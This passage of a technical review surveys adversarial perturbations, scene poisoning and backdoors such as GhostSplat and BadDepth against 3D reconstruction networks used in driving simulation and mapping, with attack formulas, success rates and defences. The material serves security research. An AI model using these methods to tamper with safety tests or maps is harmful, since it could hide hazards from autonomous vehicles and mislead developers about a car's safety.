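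Results also varied widely between detectors. Making the car look like road fooled YOLOv3 in 11 per cent of cases and YOLOv8 in 100 per cent, although YOLOv8 had detected the unaltered car in only 50 views, compared with 126 for YOLOv3. The effect was weaker on a scene reconstructed from photographs of a real car. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, dropped from a mean of 0.55 to 0.35.

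The stop sign example is more relevant to driving than the car example. The cameras above the car were at average heights of 12 to 30 metres, which is realistic for a drone but not for a car's cameras. The sign was viewed from ground level over an arc in front of it, much as a driver would see it. But the alteration to the sign is harder to hide from an inspector. Someone walking around the scene never sees the roof of the car, whereas the most natural place to inspect the sign is from the front, where they would see a clock too.

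The group also tried two existing defences, programming both itself because neither had public code. DefenseSplat, which filters fine detail out of rendered images before refitting the scene, restored an average of 6 per cent of the lost detection. DEGauss, which modifies a clean scene to make later editing harder, restored 2.5 per cent. DefenseSplat's result is unsurprising, because the method was designed to remove the fine texture of Poison-splat, and a picture of a clock doesn't depend on such texture.

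### Changes of colour and changes of shape

CLOAK used the same 3D car under all three textures, so only its appearance changed between views. DAGGER can also change the position, size, rotation and opacity of Gaussians, but its published tests changed only colour. ComplicitSplat refits the scene and can add Gaussians, so it may also change the shape. The paper measures only rendered images and detections, so the size of any change in shape is unknown.

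Its results suggest that view-dependent colour isn't always essential. When each Gaussian had a single fixed colour, the grass camouflage still lowered YOLOv8's average precision on the car from 0.31 to 0.03, compared with 0.02 when colour could vary with direction. This test covered only the attacked viewpoints, so it doesn't show how well a fixed-colour version stays hidden from other viewpoints. A fixed false colour on the roof might be hidden well enough, since the roof can't be seen from the street.

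Some simulators, including Lindström's SplatAD, render LiDAR data and camera images from the same Gaussians. Recolouring a car to match the road would hide it from some camera-based detectors, but the simulated LiDAR would still measure its distance correctly, so software that combines both sensors might still avoid it. Moving the car or making its Gaussians transparent would change both kinds of data consistently.

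Someone with write access can change a scene's shape without an optimised attack, by using ordinary editing software to select the Gaussians of a sign and delete them or shift them three metres. The result is consistent from every viewpoint, so it is convincing if nobody has the original. By contrast, optimised changes to shape can leave traces. According to Hull and colleagues, MPAM-3DGS, an earlier attack that changed the position, size, rotation, colour and opacity of Gaussians, often left jagged edges and misaligned shapes.

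### Why developers rebuild recorded drives

The simplest way to test driving software is an open-loop test, which replays a recording and checks what the software would have done. If the software decides to brake, the car in the recording still continues, so the test can't show whether braking would have prevented a collision. In a closed-loop test, the software's decision moves the simulated car, the simulator renders what the cameras would see from the new position, and the software decides again.

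Closed-loop tests need images from places where the recording car never was. Game engines can produce them, but artists have to build the scenes. Lindström argues that reconstructed scenes capture more of the variety of real streets with less effort, and that testing on roads alone would take billions of miles. The need for simulated sensor data is greatest for end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Testers can check a separate planning module with a list of objects and their positions, but an end-to-end network needs simulated images or LiDAR data throughout the test.

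NeuroNCAP, a benchmark from 2024, puts camera-based planners on a collision course in streets reconstructed from nuScenes recordings and measures how often they crash. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) used similar reconstructions for training. It placed a vehicle from the scene on a path towards the recording car, rendered the images and paired them with a path that avoids the collision. After training on 100 such scenarios together with ordinary recordings, the planner SparseDrive crashed in 28.2 per cent of NeuroNCAP runs, down from 52.7 per cent. The crash rate of another planner, UniAD, fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent.

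How an attacker could introduce a false scene depends on where the scenes come from. A company that reconstructs its own recordings on its own computers is exposed mainly to insiders and intruders. Attackers can tamper more easily with shared parts, such as the vehicles that some simulators insert from outside libraries. The same stored vehicle can appear in any number of streets, so one altered car could affect many tests.

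Tampering could also enter through outside recordings. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities into 4,244 simulator scenarios. It checked them by replaying the human driver's path against an independent map, and accepted the 2,201 scenarios that produced a high driving score. This check could catch a false obstacle in the driver's path, but probably not one in a neighbouring lane. The planners tested received object positions and map data instead of images, so altered colours in a scene would not have reached them.

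Tampering with stored Gaussians also doesn't directly affect simulators that generate video without an explicit 3D scene. Lindström places the Waymo World Model and NVIDIA's Cosmos in this group. He adds that researchers increasingly use reconstructed scenes to guide such models, which could expose them to the same tampering.

### From an altered object to a wrong result

A simulator typically describes a car in two ways. It renders Gaussians to produce what the planner sees, and it uses a 3D box to detect collisions. An attacker who changes only one creates a mismatch between what the planner sees and how the simulator scores its driving. The following outcomes are inferences from this design, not experimental results.

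| Change | Likely response of the software | Possible test result |
|---|---|---|
| A parked car takes on the colours of the road | It fails to avoid the car | Wrong fail |
| A dark, hard-to-see car becomes bright | It brakes earlier than it would on a real road | Wrong pass |
| A stop sign looks like a clock | It doesn't stop | Wrong fail if the simulator's map contains the sign |
| Someone deletes an obstacle and its box | It has nothing to avoid | Wrong pass |

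Wrong passes are more dangerous than wrong failures. Developers investigate failures and may discover the altered car in the images, but they have less reason to investigate a pass. However, the published attacks mostly cause wrong failures, because they make objects harder to recognise. Nobody in these studies tried to make a hazard easier to see, although this should be possible with the same methods.

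An altered scene used in training could teach a planner to respond wrongly. If a car in a CriticalScenes scenario looked like empty road while the paired path still swerved around it, the planner would learn to swerve for no visible reason. Theocharous and colleagues would probably catch this case, because they run a detector on the rendered images to confirm that the inserted car is recognisable. They also inspect the scenes by eye, but they don't describe a similar automatic check for signs or other parts of the background.

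The studies discussed here don't show a tampered scene leading all the way to a wrong safety result. The attack papers test effects only up to the detector, and *ComplicitSplat* leaves closed-loop planning to future work. A missed detection in one image also doesn't necessarily change a driving decision, since the planner receives information from many images as the vehicle approaches an object.

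An experiment without an attacker provides good evidence that a car's appearance in a reconstructed scene can change a test result. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the same planner in nine reconstructed Waymo scenes and changed only how one other car was rendered. The standard reconstruction showed gaps and distortions when the simulation exposed sides of the car that the recording had not captured. With that reconstruction, 12 of 54 runs were free of collisions, compared with 34 of 54 when the researchers used a complete car generated from a single recorded image. The simulator used the same boxes to detect collisions in both cases, so the difference came from the planner's response to the car's appearance. An attacker who controls that appearance could therefore plausibly change a test result.

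### Tampering compared with ordinary simulation errors

*RECAST* reports a difference of 41 percentage points between two ordinary ways of rendering a car (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 56), which is as large as many effects that an attacker might want. The experiment has no real-world reference runs, so it doesn't show how often the planner would have crashed on a real road.

In *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026), a steering network drove a real car along a 450-metre street in Munich three times and finished every run. In a reconstruction of the street with images from CARLA's game engine, it failed all three runs after about a fifth of the route. With images rendered from Gaussians, it finished all three, but it was outside the intended corridor in 67 per cent of the recorded positions. Three runs with one network on one street are little evidence, but they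 show that simulated images can make a network fail a route it completes in reality, even when nobody has tampered with them.

A successful attack on a single object can still affect detection much more than the usual rendering errors do. In NeuroNCAP, before the extra training, SparseDrive detected 93.5 per cent of the relevant cars within 5 to 35 metres and UniAD detected 91.5 per cent, so rendering errors can have hidden at most 6.5 per cent of the cars from SparseDrive and 8.5 per cent from UniAD. ComplicitSplat removed about half of the detections of the car it targeted, although it used overhead views and different detectors.

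The effect on a whole test programme depends on how many tests contain the altered object. Theocharous and colleagues ran each planner 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, 100 times for each of 20 combinations of scene and scenario. An attacker who controlled the outcome of one combination could change the overall collision rate by up to 5 percentage points. This could hide or reverse UniAD's improvement of 1.5 points, but not SparseDrive's improvement of 24.5 points. In a suite of 1,000 equally weighted streets, one altered street could change the result by at most 0.1 points. If an altered car from a shared library appeared in 200 of those streets, it could change the result by up to 20 points.

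A single reconstructed street similarly makes up a small share of the training data in CriticalScenes. The 100 training scenarios came from 39 streets and supplied 3,789 of the 7,820 training frames, so one street contributed about 97 frames on average, or 1.2 per cent of the total. It is unknown whether so few frames could teach a planner a dangerous response.

Ordinary reconstruction errors also make tampering harder to notice. If a planner hits a car that looks distorted, a developer may reasonably blame the reconstruction and discard the test, but if the altered car looks clean, the developer may blame the planner and spend time trying to fix a fault it doesn't have. Running the same planner on the original recording could help show whether the reconstruction or the planner is at fault, but only for viewpoints the recording contains.

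## Altered inputs to networks that reconstruct a scene in one pass

A one-pass network lets an attacker calculate the effect of an altered photograph before the victim uses it. With a NeRF or 3DGS scene, a poisoner has to predict how the victim's fit will turn out, but the weights of a one-pass network are already fixed when the photographs arrive. An attacker with a copy of the network can give it altered images, look at the resulting scene, and improve the images until the scene is wrong enough. An attacker without a copy can estimate the same information from the network's outputs. (A backdoor such as GhostSplat works differently, because the attacker tampers with the network before the victim adopts it.)

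All but one of the attacks in this section are digital. Researchers tested them on rooms, plants, household objects and general-purpose recordings of indoor and outdoor places, not on recordings of driving.

### Many small changes in the right direction

Let F be the network, I the set of input images, δ the changes to them, and R(G, v) the rendering of a scene G from viewpoint v. An attacker who only wants to do damage (an untargeted attack) looks for the δ that maximises

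‖R(F(I + δ), v) − R(F(I), v)‖²,

provided that no pixel value changes by more than ε. An attacker who wants a particular false picture B (a targeted attack) minimises

‖R(F(I + δ), v) − B‖²

under the same limit. The attacker can also replace the rendering in these formulas with the network's depth, camera poses or 3D points.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker adds a little random noise to the input images, then changes their pixels in small, repeated steps. DAGGER takes the same kind of steps but changes the numbers in a scene file. After each step, the program moves any pixel value that has gone past the limit back to it, which is the "projection".

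Changes too small to notice can have a large effect when they add up across many pixels. Suppose the estimated depth of a kerb depends on 10,000 pixel values, and raising any one of them by one brightness level moves the kerb 0.1 millimetres nearer or farther. Random changes of eight levels per pixel mostly cancel out, typically moving the kerb about 8 centimetres. If an attacker instead brightens or darkens each pixel according to which pushes the kerb farther away, changes of the same size move it 8 metres. Real networks aren't this simple, but random noise is generally a weak attack on them for the same reason.

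### Attacks on generalizable NeRFs

In *NeRFool*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) attacked NeRFs that work on new scenes without being fitted to them. Such a network finds the colour and density at a point in space by locating the point in each input image and reading the image features there. It then adds up colours along each ray, as an ordinary NeRF does. The attackers knew the network's weights and altered all of its input images, usually four. Their main real-world data was LLFF, eight scenes photographed from the front, including a fern and a room.

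The PSNR of IBRNet's renderings fell from 23.7 to 13.3 decibels when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. MVSNeRF was the most robust of the three networks tested, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its more accurate estimate of the scene's shape.

They also tested whether the damage came from colour or density. In the room scene, IBRNet scored 28.7 decibels on clean images. Combining colours from the attacked images with densities from the clean images gave 26.7 decibels, while the reverse combination gave 17.6. Most of the damage to IBRNet was therefore to shape, and the depth images were also visibly wrong. Wrong shapes matter more for a map than wrong colours. IBRNet's colours may have been less affected because it blends them from the input images instead of predicting them directly. MVSNeRF does predict colours directly, and its attacked colours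 did about as much harm as its attacked densities.

A perturbation that Fu and colleagues designed for one viewpoint hardly affected others, because rays from one camera position pass through only some of the points in a scene. When they reused the altered images to render other views, IBRNet still averaged 23.4 decibels on LLFF. They then designed perturbations for many viewpoints at once, interpolating between known camera positions, and added a term that rewards errors in depth. A single set of these altered images lowered the average over different viewpoints to 13.7 decibels, though views at the edge of the sampled range remained harder to damage.

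*Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs* (Meng, Manicke and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called IL2-NeRF. It is meant to limit the L2 norm of the changes to an image (the square root of the sum of their squares) rather than the change to each pixel value. The attack again requires the network's weights and the camera poses. On LLFF, IBRNet's score under IL2-NeRF fell from 21.9 decibels with a limit of 8 to 12.2 with a limit of 256, compared with 12.6 under NeRFool in the same tests. GNT scored 12.5 under IL2-NeRF and 13.9 under NeRFool. The depth images also got worse as the limit rose.

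It's doubtful whether the changes were as small as this limit implies. An image of 1,000 × 750 pixels has 2.25 million colour values, so a true L2 limit of 256 levels would allow an average change of about 0.17 levels per value. However, the published procedure clips the change to each value separately, to between −ε and ε, so an ε of 256 would allow any change at all. Meng and colleagues also found that cutting the step size by a factor of 1,000 made the attack stronger on average. This is hard to explain if the search for harmful changes does the damage. It suggests that the initial random noise may already be large enough to cause much of the damage. The results therefore don't establish that a less visible perturbation can match NeRFool.

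### Adding and deleting objects

Horváth and Józsa (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, used the second formula to make IBRNet render a chosen false picture. They edited clean renderings by hand, then searched for small changes to the input images that would make the network produce the edited versions. The attack changed the shape of a fern, removed part of an orchid scene and added an object to a room. It changed no pixel value in the input images by more than about 1 per cent of the brightness range.

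Success depended on how many input images the attacker could alter. Horváth and Józsa counted an attack as successful if the average pixel distance from the false picture was below 0.015, and as a failure if it was above 0.020. With ten input images, the distance was 0.022 when they altered two, 0.016 when they altered four and 0.011 when they altered all ten. An attacker who contributes a few images to a shared collection would therefore probably fail, but one who supplies a whole recording could succeed.

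Additional input images protect the scene only if the attacker has not altered them. NeRFool altered every image, so each additional one gave the attacker more pixels to change, and IBRNet lost more quality with ten input images than with four.

Horváth and Józsa also limited the changes to a small square in the centre of each image, where pixels could take any value. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels in all ten images worked as well as faint changes across the whole image, and it altered parts of the rendering far from the patch. A sticker on a wall could not yet reproduce this attack, because the patch stayed in the centre of every image regardless of the camera's position, and its pixels differed from image to image. Horváth and Józsa didn't examine depth, so it is unknown whether the added objects had a believable shape.

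### Networks that output Gaussians

In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked the one-pass 3DGS networks DepthSplat, which needs camera poses as input, and NoPoSplat and AnySplat, which don't. Each network received two images from RE10K or DL3DV, two large collections of indoor and outdoor scenes. The table combines the results for attackers who know the weights. All the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, but the datasets and numbers of images differ, so the table can't be used to rank the NeRFs against the Gaussian networks.

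| Network | Study and data | Clean images (dB) | Altered images (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | NeRFool, LLFF | 23.7 | 13.3 |
| MVSNeRF | NeRFool, LLFF | 23.2 | 16.6 |
| GNT | NeRFool, LLFF | 23.7 | 14.3 |
| DepthSplat | AdvSplat, RE10K | 21.1 | 6.8 |
| NoPoSplat | AdvSplat, RE10K | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| AnySplat | AdvSplat, RE10K | 18.9 | 10.2 |

The attack greatly changed the colours and opacities of the Gaussians. It could also shift the whole coordinate system in the two networks that work without poses, so that a rendering showed the scene from the wrong position. Part of the loss in PSNR may therefore come from displacement rather than damage to the scene. A displaced street could be worse for mapping than a damaged one, because it might still look normal.

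A company that offers reconstruction as an online service may keep its model's weights secret. Qiao and colleagues developed two black-box attacks that need only the images sent to the service and the renderings it returns. One estimates how to change the images to increase the error by adding random changes to the originals, separately subtracting the same changes from them, and checking which version causes the larger error. The other tries a batch of random changes, keeps the more harmful half, and samples the next batch around those. Both attacks change only the coarser patterns in an image, which reduces the number of values to search to about a seventh.

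The black-box attacks were nearly as effective as the white-box one. Qiao and colleagues measured them with LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts, with higher values meaning the images are less alike. For DepthSplat on RE10K, LPIPS rose from 0.23 to 0.58 with the first method and 0.51 with the second, compared with 0.59 for an attacker who knows the weights.

These attacks need many queries. Qiao and colleagues give no total, but their settings imply about 800,000 reconstructions with the first method and 400,000 with the second for a single pair of images. At one reconstruction per second, the first would take about nine days and the second about five. A commercial service could limit the number of requests or notice hundreds of thousands of nearly identical ones. An attacker who can run the same software on their own computers avoids both defenses.

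### Transfer from one network to another

The attacker could avoid queries by designing the perturbation on a different network and hoping that it also fools the victim's network. Qiao and colleagues tested all six source-victim pairings of their three networks on RE10K, and the transferred perturbations lowered PSNR by at most 1.1 decibels. DepthSplat's PSNR, for example, fell from 21.1 to 20.3 decibels with perturbations designed for NoPoSplat, and to 20.1 with those designed for AnySplat. They conclude that transfer is infeasible between these networks, which have different designs and training data and so extract different features from the same image.

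PSNR may understate the effect a little. The images designed for NoPoSplat raised DepthSplat's LPIPS from 0.23 to 0.41, about half the increase a direct attack caused, although the renderings looked nearly normal. Some of this increase could come from the added noise showing up in the renderings.

The poor transfer of attacks between networks protects a company that trains its own network and keeps it private, but not one that uses a public network unchanged, because the attacker can download the same weights.

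### Why the altered images have to agree

Many one-pass networks estimate depth by matching features between two images, so an attacker has to make the features match at the wrong depth. Suppose a kerb 20 metres away has a match score of 0.9 at that depth and about 0.5 at all others. Unrelated noise on the two images might lower these scores to 0.6 and 0.4, and the network would still estimate 20 metres. A coordinated attack also lowers the score at 20 metres to 0.6, but it changes both images so that the kerb in one matches a different spot in the other, with a score of 0.8 at 40 metres. The network then estimates 40 metres. With more images, the false matches have to support the same false position, or the remaining correct matches may outweigh them.

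Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, attacked VGGT, a large network that predicts camera poses, depth images and a point cloud from a set of photographs in one pass. They trained a second network, MVAP-G, which takes all the photographs together as input and produces a different faint perturbation for each. They trained it to make VGGT place the points as close as possible to the origin of the coordinate system, which collapses the scene.

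The damage was measured by Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The values have no stated physical unit, so they can't be converted into metres. On CO3D, a collection of recordings of everyday objects, the distance with eight photographs was 0.67 for random noise and 2.01 for MVAP-G. Adding one fixed pattern to every photograph in every scene also gave 0.67. This result shows that, to agree between views, the changes have to fit the scene and each camera's position in it rather than be identical in every photograph.

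An ordinary attack that searched for new perturbations for each scene reached 1.96, nearly as much as MVAP-G, but it took 25 to 200 seconds, while MVAP-G took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Song and colleagues report that MVAP-G beat every other method in every test, but with 25 photographs from LLFF, the scene-by-scene search did slightly better, reaching 1.93 compared with 1.91 for MVAP-G.

Removing the part of MVAP-G that shares information between views had little effect with one to four photographs. With 32 photographs, however, the removal let VGGT partly recover the scene, with fragmented but recognisable objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) describes a similar result for object detection, where a patch designed for a single-view detector did poorly against a detector that combines several views.

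MVAP-G also damaged VGGT's depth images and camera poses, although Song and colleagues trained it only to damage the point cloud. They attribute this to the internal layers that all three outputs share. Training the attack requires VGGT's weights, but using it afterwards requires neither the weights nor queries to VGGT. An attacker who controls a vehicle's image stream could therefore alter the images almost as they arrive. The altered photographs had an average PSNR of 29.8 decibels against the originals, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels on the 0–255 scale.

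### A ruined scene and a plausible false one

Most of these attacks are untargeted and produce a scene that is obviously wrong. Some of AdvSplat's renderings were almost entirely white. Horváth and Józsa argue that untargeted attacks aren't a substantial real-world threat, because people easily recognise the results as unrealistic. Software could also detect these failures by rendering the scene from the positions of the input images and comparing the renderings with those images. This check should detect AdvSplat's attacks, since they maximise the difference it measures. A vehicle would still lose the reconstruction it depends on, but it could detect the failure.

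A targeted change, such as deleting an object, is harder to notice because it affects only a small part of the picture and the rest can look normal. But the attacker has to meet a stricter goal. Of the attacks described here, the only targeted one on several images controlled the picture from a chosen viewpoint, not the 3D shape.

*Geometry Cloak* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind MVAP-G, did target shape. To stop people from turning copyrighted pictures into 3D models, the researchers slightly altered a picture so that TGS, a network that builds a Gaussian model of an object from one image, would output points that form chosen letters when seen from a certain direction. TGS first estimates a point cloud and then attaches Gaussians to it. Disturbing the image features had little effect, but the point cloud was much easier to manipulate. The attack requires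 the network's weights, and it involved only one photograph of one object, so no other views could contradict the false points.

Some untargeted attacks might also produce plausible errors at lower strength. MVAP-G pulls all points towards the origin. If a weaker version shrank the whole scene by 10 per cent, including the distances between cameras, every rendering would look the same, but a kerb 20 metres away would be reconstructed at 18 metres. LiDAR or a wheel sensor could reveal the error. Song and colleagues didn't test this, and VGGT's depths and poses might not shrink by the same proportion.

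### Training on attacked images

Of the five main attack studies, only NeRFool tested a defence. Fu and colleagues used adversarial training, which attacks the images during training and adjusts the network to give the right result anyway. When they trained GNT this way from the start, its score under attack on one scene, a model fortress, rose from 14.6 to 25.0 decibels. Quality on clean images fell by 0.4 to 2.2 decibels over four scenes, and each training step needs extra computation to produce the attacked images.

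Fine-tuning the network on attacked images of the particular scene worked better. IBRNet's average score under attack rose from 12.6 to 25.4 decibels, while its clean score fell only from 26.0 to 25.7. GNT's clean score rose in seven of the eight scenes. Fine-tuning on clean images alone improved quality without an attack but made IBRNet more vulnerable, and its score for the flower scene under attack fell from 15.1 to 12.3 decibels.

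Fine-tuning for each scene gives better results, but it gives up much of the speed of a one-pass network and requires trustworthy photographs of the same place. A map maker won't have these if all the images of a street come from one attacker. The tests also used the same limit of 8 levels in training and in the attack, so they provide little evidence about larger changes.

### Printed patterns and road scenes

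NeRFool, IL2-NeRF, AdvSplat, MVAP-G and the attack by Horváth and Józsa all alter stored images. None of these studies tested a perturbation by printing or projecting it and photographing the result. An attacker would need access to the images as they pass from the camera to the network, or to the store of uploaded images. Compression during upload might also weaken such faint changes.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) physically tested an attack on tabletop objects in *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*. They placed each object on a disc made of identical wedges, which looks nearly the same from different sides. A network that relies on the background to find camera poses therefore places cameras in similar positions when they are really far apart. With the disc in place, DUSt3R, which predicts a 3D coordinate for every pixel, failed to reconstruct a banana. Wedges with a pattern copied from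 an ordinary tabletop noticeably affected several pose networks, and an optimised pattern had a larger effect.

*PatchPoison* (2026) points out that such a pattern is conspicuous and must be in place before anyone takes the photographs. It would also be less effective on a street, because a car drives past most objects instead of around them, so the pattern would not fill much of every image as a disc on a table does. The car's satellite receiver and inertial unit also provide a rough path that the software can compare with the estimated poses.

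The only driving data in the main attack studies is Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes and one of seven datasets Song and colleagues used to train MVAP-G. They report no separate results for it. It is unclear whether the attacks would work on real drives. A car with six cameras supplies far more images than the two used in AdvSplat, and its LiDAR measurements could contradict a false depth. But an attacker who controls the whole upload can alter all the images, and neighbouring car cameras usually overlap only a little, so few other views may show the same kerb.

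## Backdoors in shared reconstruction networks

An attacker who poisons a one-pass network before the victim adopts it can prepare a false object without knowing where it will appear. The poisoned weights contain a general rule, so one downloaded file can produce the same kind of false object in any number of places. By contrast, the poisoned photographs of *StealthAttack* and *IPA-NeRF* and the poisoned models of Hong and colleagues each affect one scene. Qiao and colleagues leave the weights alone and compute new changes for each set of images.

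In *GhostSplat*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three networks that output Gaussians: pixelSplat, MVSplat and DepthSplat. When the input images contain a certain faint pattern, the network adds an object to the scene or makes a hole in it. Without the pattern, it reconstructs the scene almost normally. All the tests were digital and used RE10K, which consists mainly of walkthroughs of homes, and ACID, a collection of aerial videos of coastlines.

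### What the attacker has to control

The attacker starts with a network's public weights, trains them further on a mixture of normal and falsified examples, and publishes the result, perhaps as a new version. The user downloads the network and runs it without retraining. This is a supply-chain attack, because the tampering happens before the network reaches its user. The user could compare the file's checksum with one from the original developer, but that wouldn't help if the developer is the attacker, or if the user believes the new version is an improvement.

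The attacker must also get the pattern into the victim's images, either while the camera records them or during later processing or transmission. An outsider would struggle to get access to both the weights and a car's image stream. A contributor to a crowdsourced map could more easily add the pattern, since they control their own uploads. Compression during upload would probably not stop them, because the main attack worked just as well after JPEG compression, blurring and resampling.

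Someone with the weights and the images could also attack an untouched network, as in the previous section. A backdoor takes less work to use because the attacker adds the same pattern everywhere, without camera poses or computation for each scene. It also puts a chosen object at a chosen position, while most attacks on untouched networks only ruin the scene.

The number of possible victims depends on how widely developers share a network. *VGGT* (2025) has publicly available weights and reports that the network also works well as a starting point for other tasks. Some later systems keep those weights frozen and train only new parts on top. A backdoor in such a shared network could pass into several products, although Gao and colleagues didn't test VGGT.

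### How a faint pattern moves a surface

Let C(p, d) be the match score that a one-pass network computes for pixel p at candidate depth d. The network gives each candidate the weight

w(d) = exp(C(p, d)/λ) / Σ exp(C(p, d′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all candidates d′, and it uses the weighted average as its estimate. The smaller λ is, the more the best match dominates.

Let d₀ be the true depth and d* the false depth that the attacker wants. On clean images, the true depth leads by the margin

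Δ = C(p, d₀) − C(p, d*).

Gao and colleagues assume that a pattern of strength ε raises the false depth's score, relative to the true one, by about Gε. The gain G measures how strongly the poisoned training has taught the network to respond to the pattern. The false depth catches up with the true one when

Gε ≥ Δ.

The main tests used a pattern with a strength of 0.03 of the full brightness range, or about 8 levels out of 255. If the margin is 0.12, the attacker needs a gain of 0.12/0.03 = 4. A pattern of strength 0.01 would need a gain of 12. The formula sets no minimum strength, but a higher gain may damage the network's normal reconstructions, which would limit how faint the pattern can be.

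Because the network averages the candidate depths, the estimated surface starts to move before the false depth scores as well as the true one. Suppose a kerb is 20 metres away, the only other candidate is 40 metres, the margin is 0.12 and λ is 0.03. The estimate on clean images is 20.4 metres. With the pattern at strength 0.03, a gain of 2 moves the estimate to 22.4 metres, a gain of 4 to 30 metres and a gain of 8 to 39.6 metres.

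This first-order model assumes that the network's response grows in proportion to the pattern's strength and that training has installed the gain. Gao and colleagues state these assumptions but don't claim to have proved them.

MVSplat assigns weights to an explicit list of 128 candidate depths. Over 40 scenes, the pattern raised the total weight of the five candidates around the false depth from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent. The change was concentrated where the object was supposed to appear. A different pattern had no such effect, and neither did the right pattern on the original network. These results support the predicted direction of the shift. However, on average more than 90 per cent of the weight was still on other depths, so the network favoured the false depth less clearly than the formula might suggest. The attack also worked on DepthSplat, which combines matching with depth cues from single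 images, so it may not rely on matching alone.

### One false object for all views

To train the network to reconstruct a solid object, Gao and colleagues chose one point in 3D space for each training scene. They calculated where that point would appear in each training picture and painted the object there. This made the object's position consistent across the pictures, so the network could produce a single scene that matched all of them.

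When the object was painted into only one of the two training views, the network didn't learn it at all. The matching test with the object in both views succeeded in 11 out of 11 new views. But the directions of the two training views, as seen from the object, differed by only about 0.2 degrees, too little for a Gaussian's colour to change much. A backdoor that shows an object only from one side might still work with widely separated views and a network whose colours can vary more with viewing direction.

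The chosen point lies straight ahead of the first camera, at a fixed fraction of the range of depths that the network searches. On a moving car, this could reveal the attack. If the network reconstructs each new pair of images separately, a false object that appears 30 metres ahead will still be 30 metres ahead after the car has driven 10 metres. A planner might treat it as a vehicle travelling at the same speed as the car. A map maker who merged the reconstructions would get a row of false objects, or would notice that the reconstructions conflict. The published tests treated each scene separately, so they don't show what would happen during a drive.

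### Success rates

To score an added object, the researchers measured colour contrast in a 64 × 64 pixel window around its expected position in each 256 × 256 pixel image. They counted an attack as successful if the average score over the views was above 0.3. The table gives results for scenes that the attacker hadn't used in training. The patterns and their strengths differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the networks by vulnerability.

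| Network and data | False content | Scenes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat, RE10K | Coloured object | 200 | 96 |
| pixelSplat, RE10K | Deleted region | 20 | 100 |
| pixelSplat, ACID | Coloured object | 13 | 77 |
| MVSplat, RE10K | Coloured object | 40 | 75 |
| MVSplat, ACID | Coloured object | 20 | 67 |
| DepthSplat, RE10K | Coloured object | 38 | 79 |

In the 200-scene test, the object appeared in 97 per cent of new views between the original cameras, typically within a few pixels of the right place. With a semi-transparent sign, the attack succeeded in only about 70 per cent of cases, and the sign's details were blurry. An attacker could therefore place a sign-shaped object more easily than one with readable lettering.

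The network never showed the false object on clean images in 200 scenes, but the true rate of false activations could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence). Similarly, deletion succeeded in all 20 scenes, but its true success rate could be 86 per cent.

The deletion score also calls for some caution, because Gao and colleagues define it as one minus the average brightness of the window. With a threshold of 0.3, an ordinary mid-grey wall would count as deleted, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of false activations. Their depth measurements are better evidence. The pattern increased the depth of the deleted region in every scene tested, by a median of 1,200 per cent, which would move a surface from 5 metres away to 65. This changes the geometry that driving software would use, but nobody tested the effect on a planner.

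The poisoned networks lost some quality on clean images. Structural similarity to the real pictures fell from 0.927 to 0.912 for pixelSplat and from 0.940 to 0.897 for DepthSplat. It barely fell for MVSplat. A careful user who had the original DepthSplat for comparison might notice the drop.

### Widely spaced cameras and small poison shares

The pixelSplat attack failed mostly when the two input cameras were far apart. The angle between them averaged 21 degrees in failed scenes and 7 degrees in successful ones. The pattern sits at the same pixels in both images, but the real scene shifts more as the cameras move apart. This presumably makes the false match harder to sustain.

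This weakness may not protect a car's front camera. The direction from the camera to a sign 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side changes by only about 0.6 degrees while the car drives 1.4 metres. Successive images would be well inside the range where the attack worked, although the researchers tested only pairs of images and did not test a car with several cameras.

The attack also needed a large share of falsified training examples. With training fixed at 4,000 steps, it failed completely when 5 or 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned. It succeeded in 75 per cent of scenes when a quarter of the examples were poisoned, and in 90 per cent when half were. Longer training might lower the necessary share. An attacker who trains the network can choose any share, but someone who can only slip images into another developer's dataset would probably struggle to poison enough of it.

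The attack can work when only one of the two images contains the pattern. On pixelSplat, adding it to the first image alone produced the object in 56 per cent of new views, compared with 5 per cent for the second alone. This difference makes sense because the attack defines the object's position relative to the first camera.

### Triggers on real roads

In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in four networks that estimate depth from a single image. They added a car to road images from the KITTI driving dataset and trained the networks to leave the car out of the depth image whenever it carried a certain patch. The attacker only has to publish a poisoned dataset that a developer then trains on, and doesn't need access to the training process or the victim's camera.

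The attack worked well when 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned. In the main tests, which poisoned 10 per cent, only 17 to 33 per cent of pixels in the attacked region had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. On clean images, 95 to 98 per cent of the poisoned networks' pixels were within that range. Guo and colleagues conclude that normal performance survived, but the root-mean-square depth error on clean images rose by 37 to 60 per cent, so the damage was larger than the share of pixels within range suggests.

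Another experiment used a printed patch stuck on the back of a real car. The car's estimated depth changed by 10 to 14 units (presumably metres) in normal conditions, and by less in simulated fog, snow and frost. The patch is easy to see, but the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the victim's images. The networks estimate depth from one image at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the car would also vanish from a reconstruction that compares several views.

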